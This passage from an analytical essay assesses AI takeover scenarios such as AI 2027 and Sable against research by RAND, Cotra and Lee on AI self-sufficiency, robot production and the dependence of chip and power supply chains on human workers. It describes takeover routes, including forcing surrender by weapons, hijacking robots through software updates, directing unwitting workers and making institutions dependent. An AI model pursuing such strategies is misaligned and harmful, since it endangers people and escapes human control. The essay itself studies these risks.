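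The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objected that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI that gained control this way could then take as long as it liked to kill the rest.

The objection fits *AI 2027*, in which the AI is effectively in charge before it kills people. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and Germany had soldiers and officials to run the Netherlands afterwards. A threat may be enough to make a government give in, but enforcing orders for years takes people or machines in the country. There is reasonable support for the stories' idea that an AI could use weapons to cause a catastrophe, but much less for the idea that weapons alone would leave it in charge.

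### Power stations, chip factories and robots

An AI that killed people early would have trouble meeting RAND's requirement that it run without human maintainers. A severe pandemic would remove the staff who keep the electricity on, and RAND expected that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records a similar view from one sceptic, who expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can maintain itself. If civilisation collapsed, the sceptic argues, the AI would therefore die out and some people would survive.

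*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), an essay first published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, treats the end of this dependence as a milestone. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AIs, with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. The work would include repairing the power supply, mining very pure quartz, etching chips and building new data centres. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. But she warns that AIs might take over sooner and keep control while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

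No company could do all of this work today. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how American cloud firms depend on Asia for chip-making, memory and assembly, while the chip factories depend on foreign equipment and materials. A second supplier helps less than it seems to. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that two chip designers may use the same factory. An AI in charge of OpenBrain would control one part of this supply chain, and people in several countries could shut down the other parts.

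Physical limits also slow an AI's growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models software that improves faster than anyone can build the power supply and data centres to run it. For illustration, the paper assumes that usable computing power grows by 25% a year, which is slow by recent standards. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes nine or ten years. Even with faster growth, an AI that knew how to make a better successor might have to wait for enough computing power to run it.

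In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI might become self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about self-driving cars and robots, puts the chance of this within 20 years below 10%, with a median of 50 years. He has watched practical problems hold back much simpler machines. Six years earlier, he had written that small delivery robots seemed about to become widespread. The robots worked, but they still weren't widespread.

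Lee thinks humanoid robots need better hands and much cheaper repairs. He estimates that going from a good prototype to 100 million or more robots would take 10 to 20 years. He also thinks the knowledge needed to run chip factories might be missing. If everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories.

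Cotra replied that poor brains probably hold robots back more than poor bodies do. She expects companies to train AIs on factory skills for profit, and more general AIs to learn the rest by trial and error. She also sees a possible shortcut, the one Sable takes, in which superintelligent AIs invent tiny self-copying machines. Lee thought this might take decades, but the Sable story largely assumes it will happen faster.

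As Cotra understands it, manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would take about ten years to reach a million a month, the rate *AI 2027* depicts by the end of 2028. To reach that rate on time, starting in 2026, production would have to double roughly every three months. *AI 2027* argues for this speed by comparison with wartime production. But wartime factories had millions of human workers from the start, and the buildup in the scenario would need a similar workforce until robots could replace it.

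The AI might not have to build all its robots in secret. RAND warns in a separate paper that once millions of robots are in use, they may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The AI would then not have to build most of the robots itself, but people would first have to buy them, and the AI would have to get past whatever protected the updates.

Until machines can do the work, the AI has to keep people working, as Sable does by making them dependent on its cures. Cotra suggested that thousands of workers who wore cameras and earpieces and followed the AI's instructions might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thought tens of millions was more likely, because a mine in Chile needs somebody on site. He expected this arrangement to be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but hoped that people wouldn't put up with it.

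If Lee is right, those workers could stop an AI by refusing to work, provided they knew they were working for it. Many wouldn't know, since power station staff don't usually know what their electricity is used for. People can also depend on the AI. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers can't operate without it, a government that cuts it off harms its own citizens at once, while the AI may have prepared for the interruption.

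In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides automation into three stages. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can barely keep it going without people, "parity" when removing the AIs would slow it down more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when it would produce more without people. An AI that killed everyone as soon as chip and power production reached adequacy would survive, but with crippled industry, so it would have good reason to wait. Cotra expects that by supremacy every country will rely on fully automated armed forces, which would make a takeover trivial. She thinks AI research may be close to adequacy, but in farming all the machines would stop if people stopped working.
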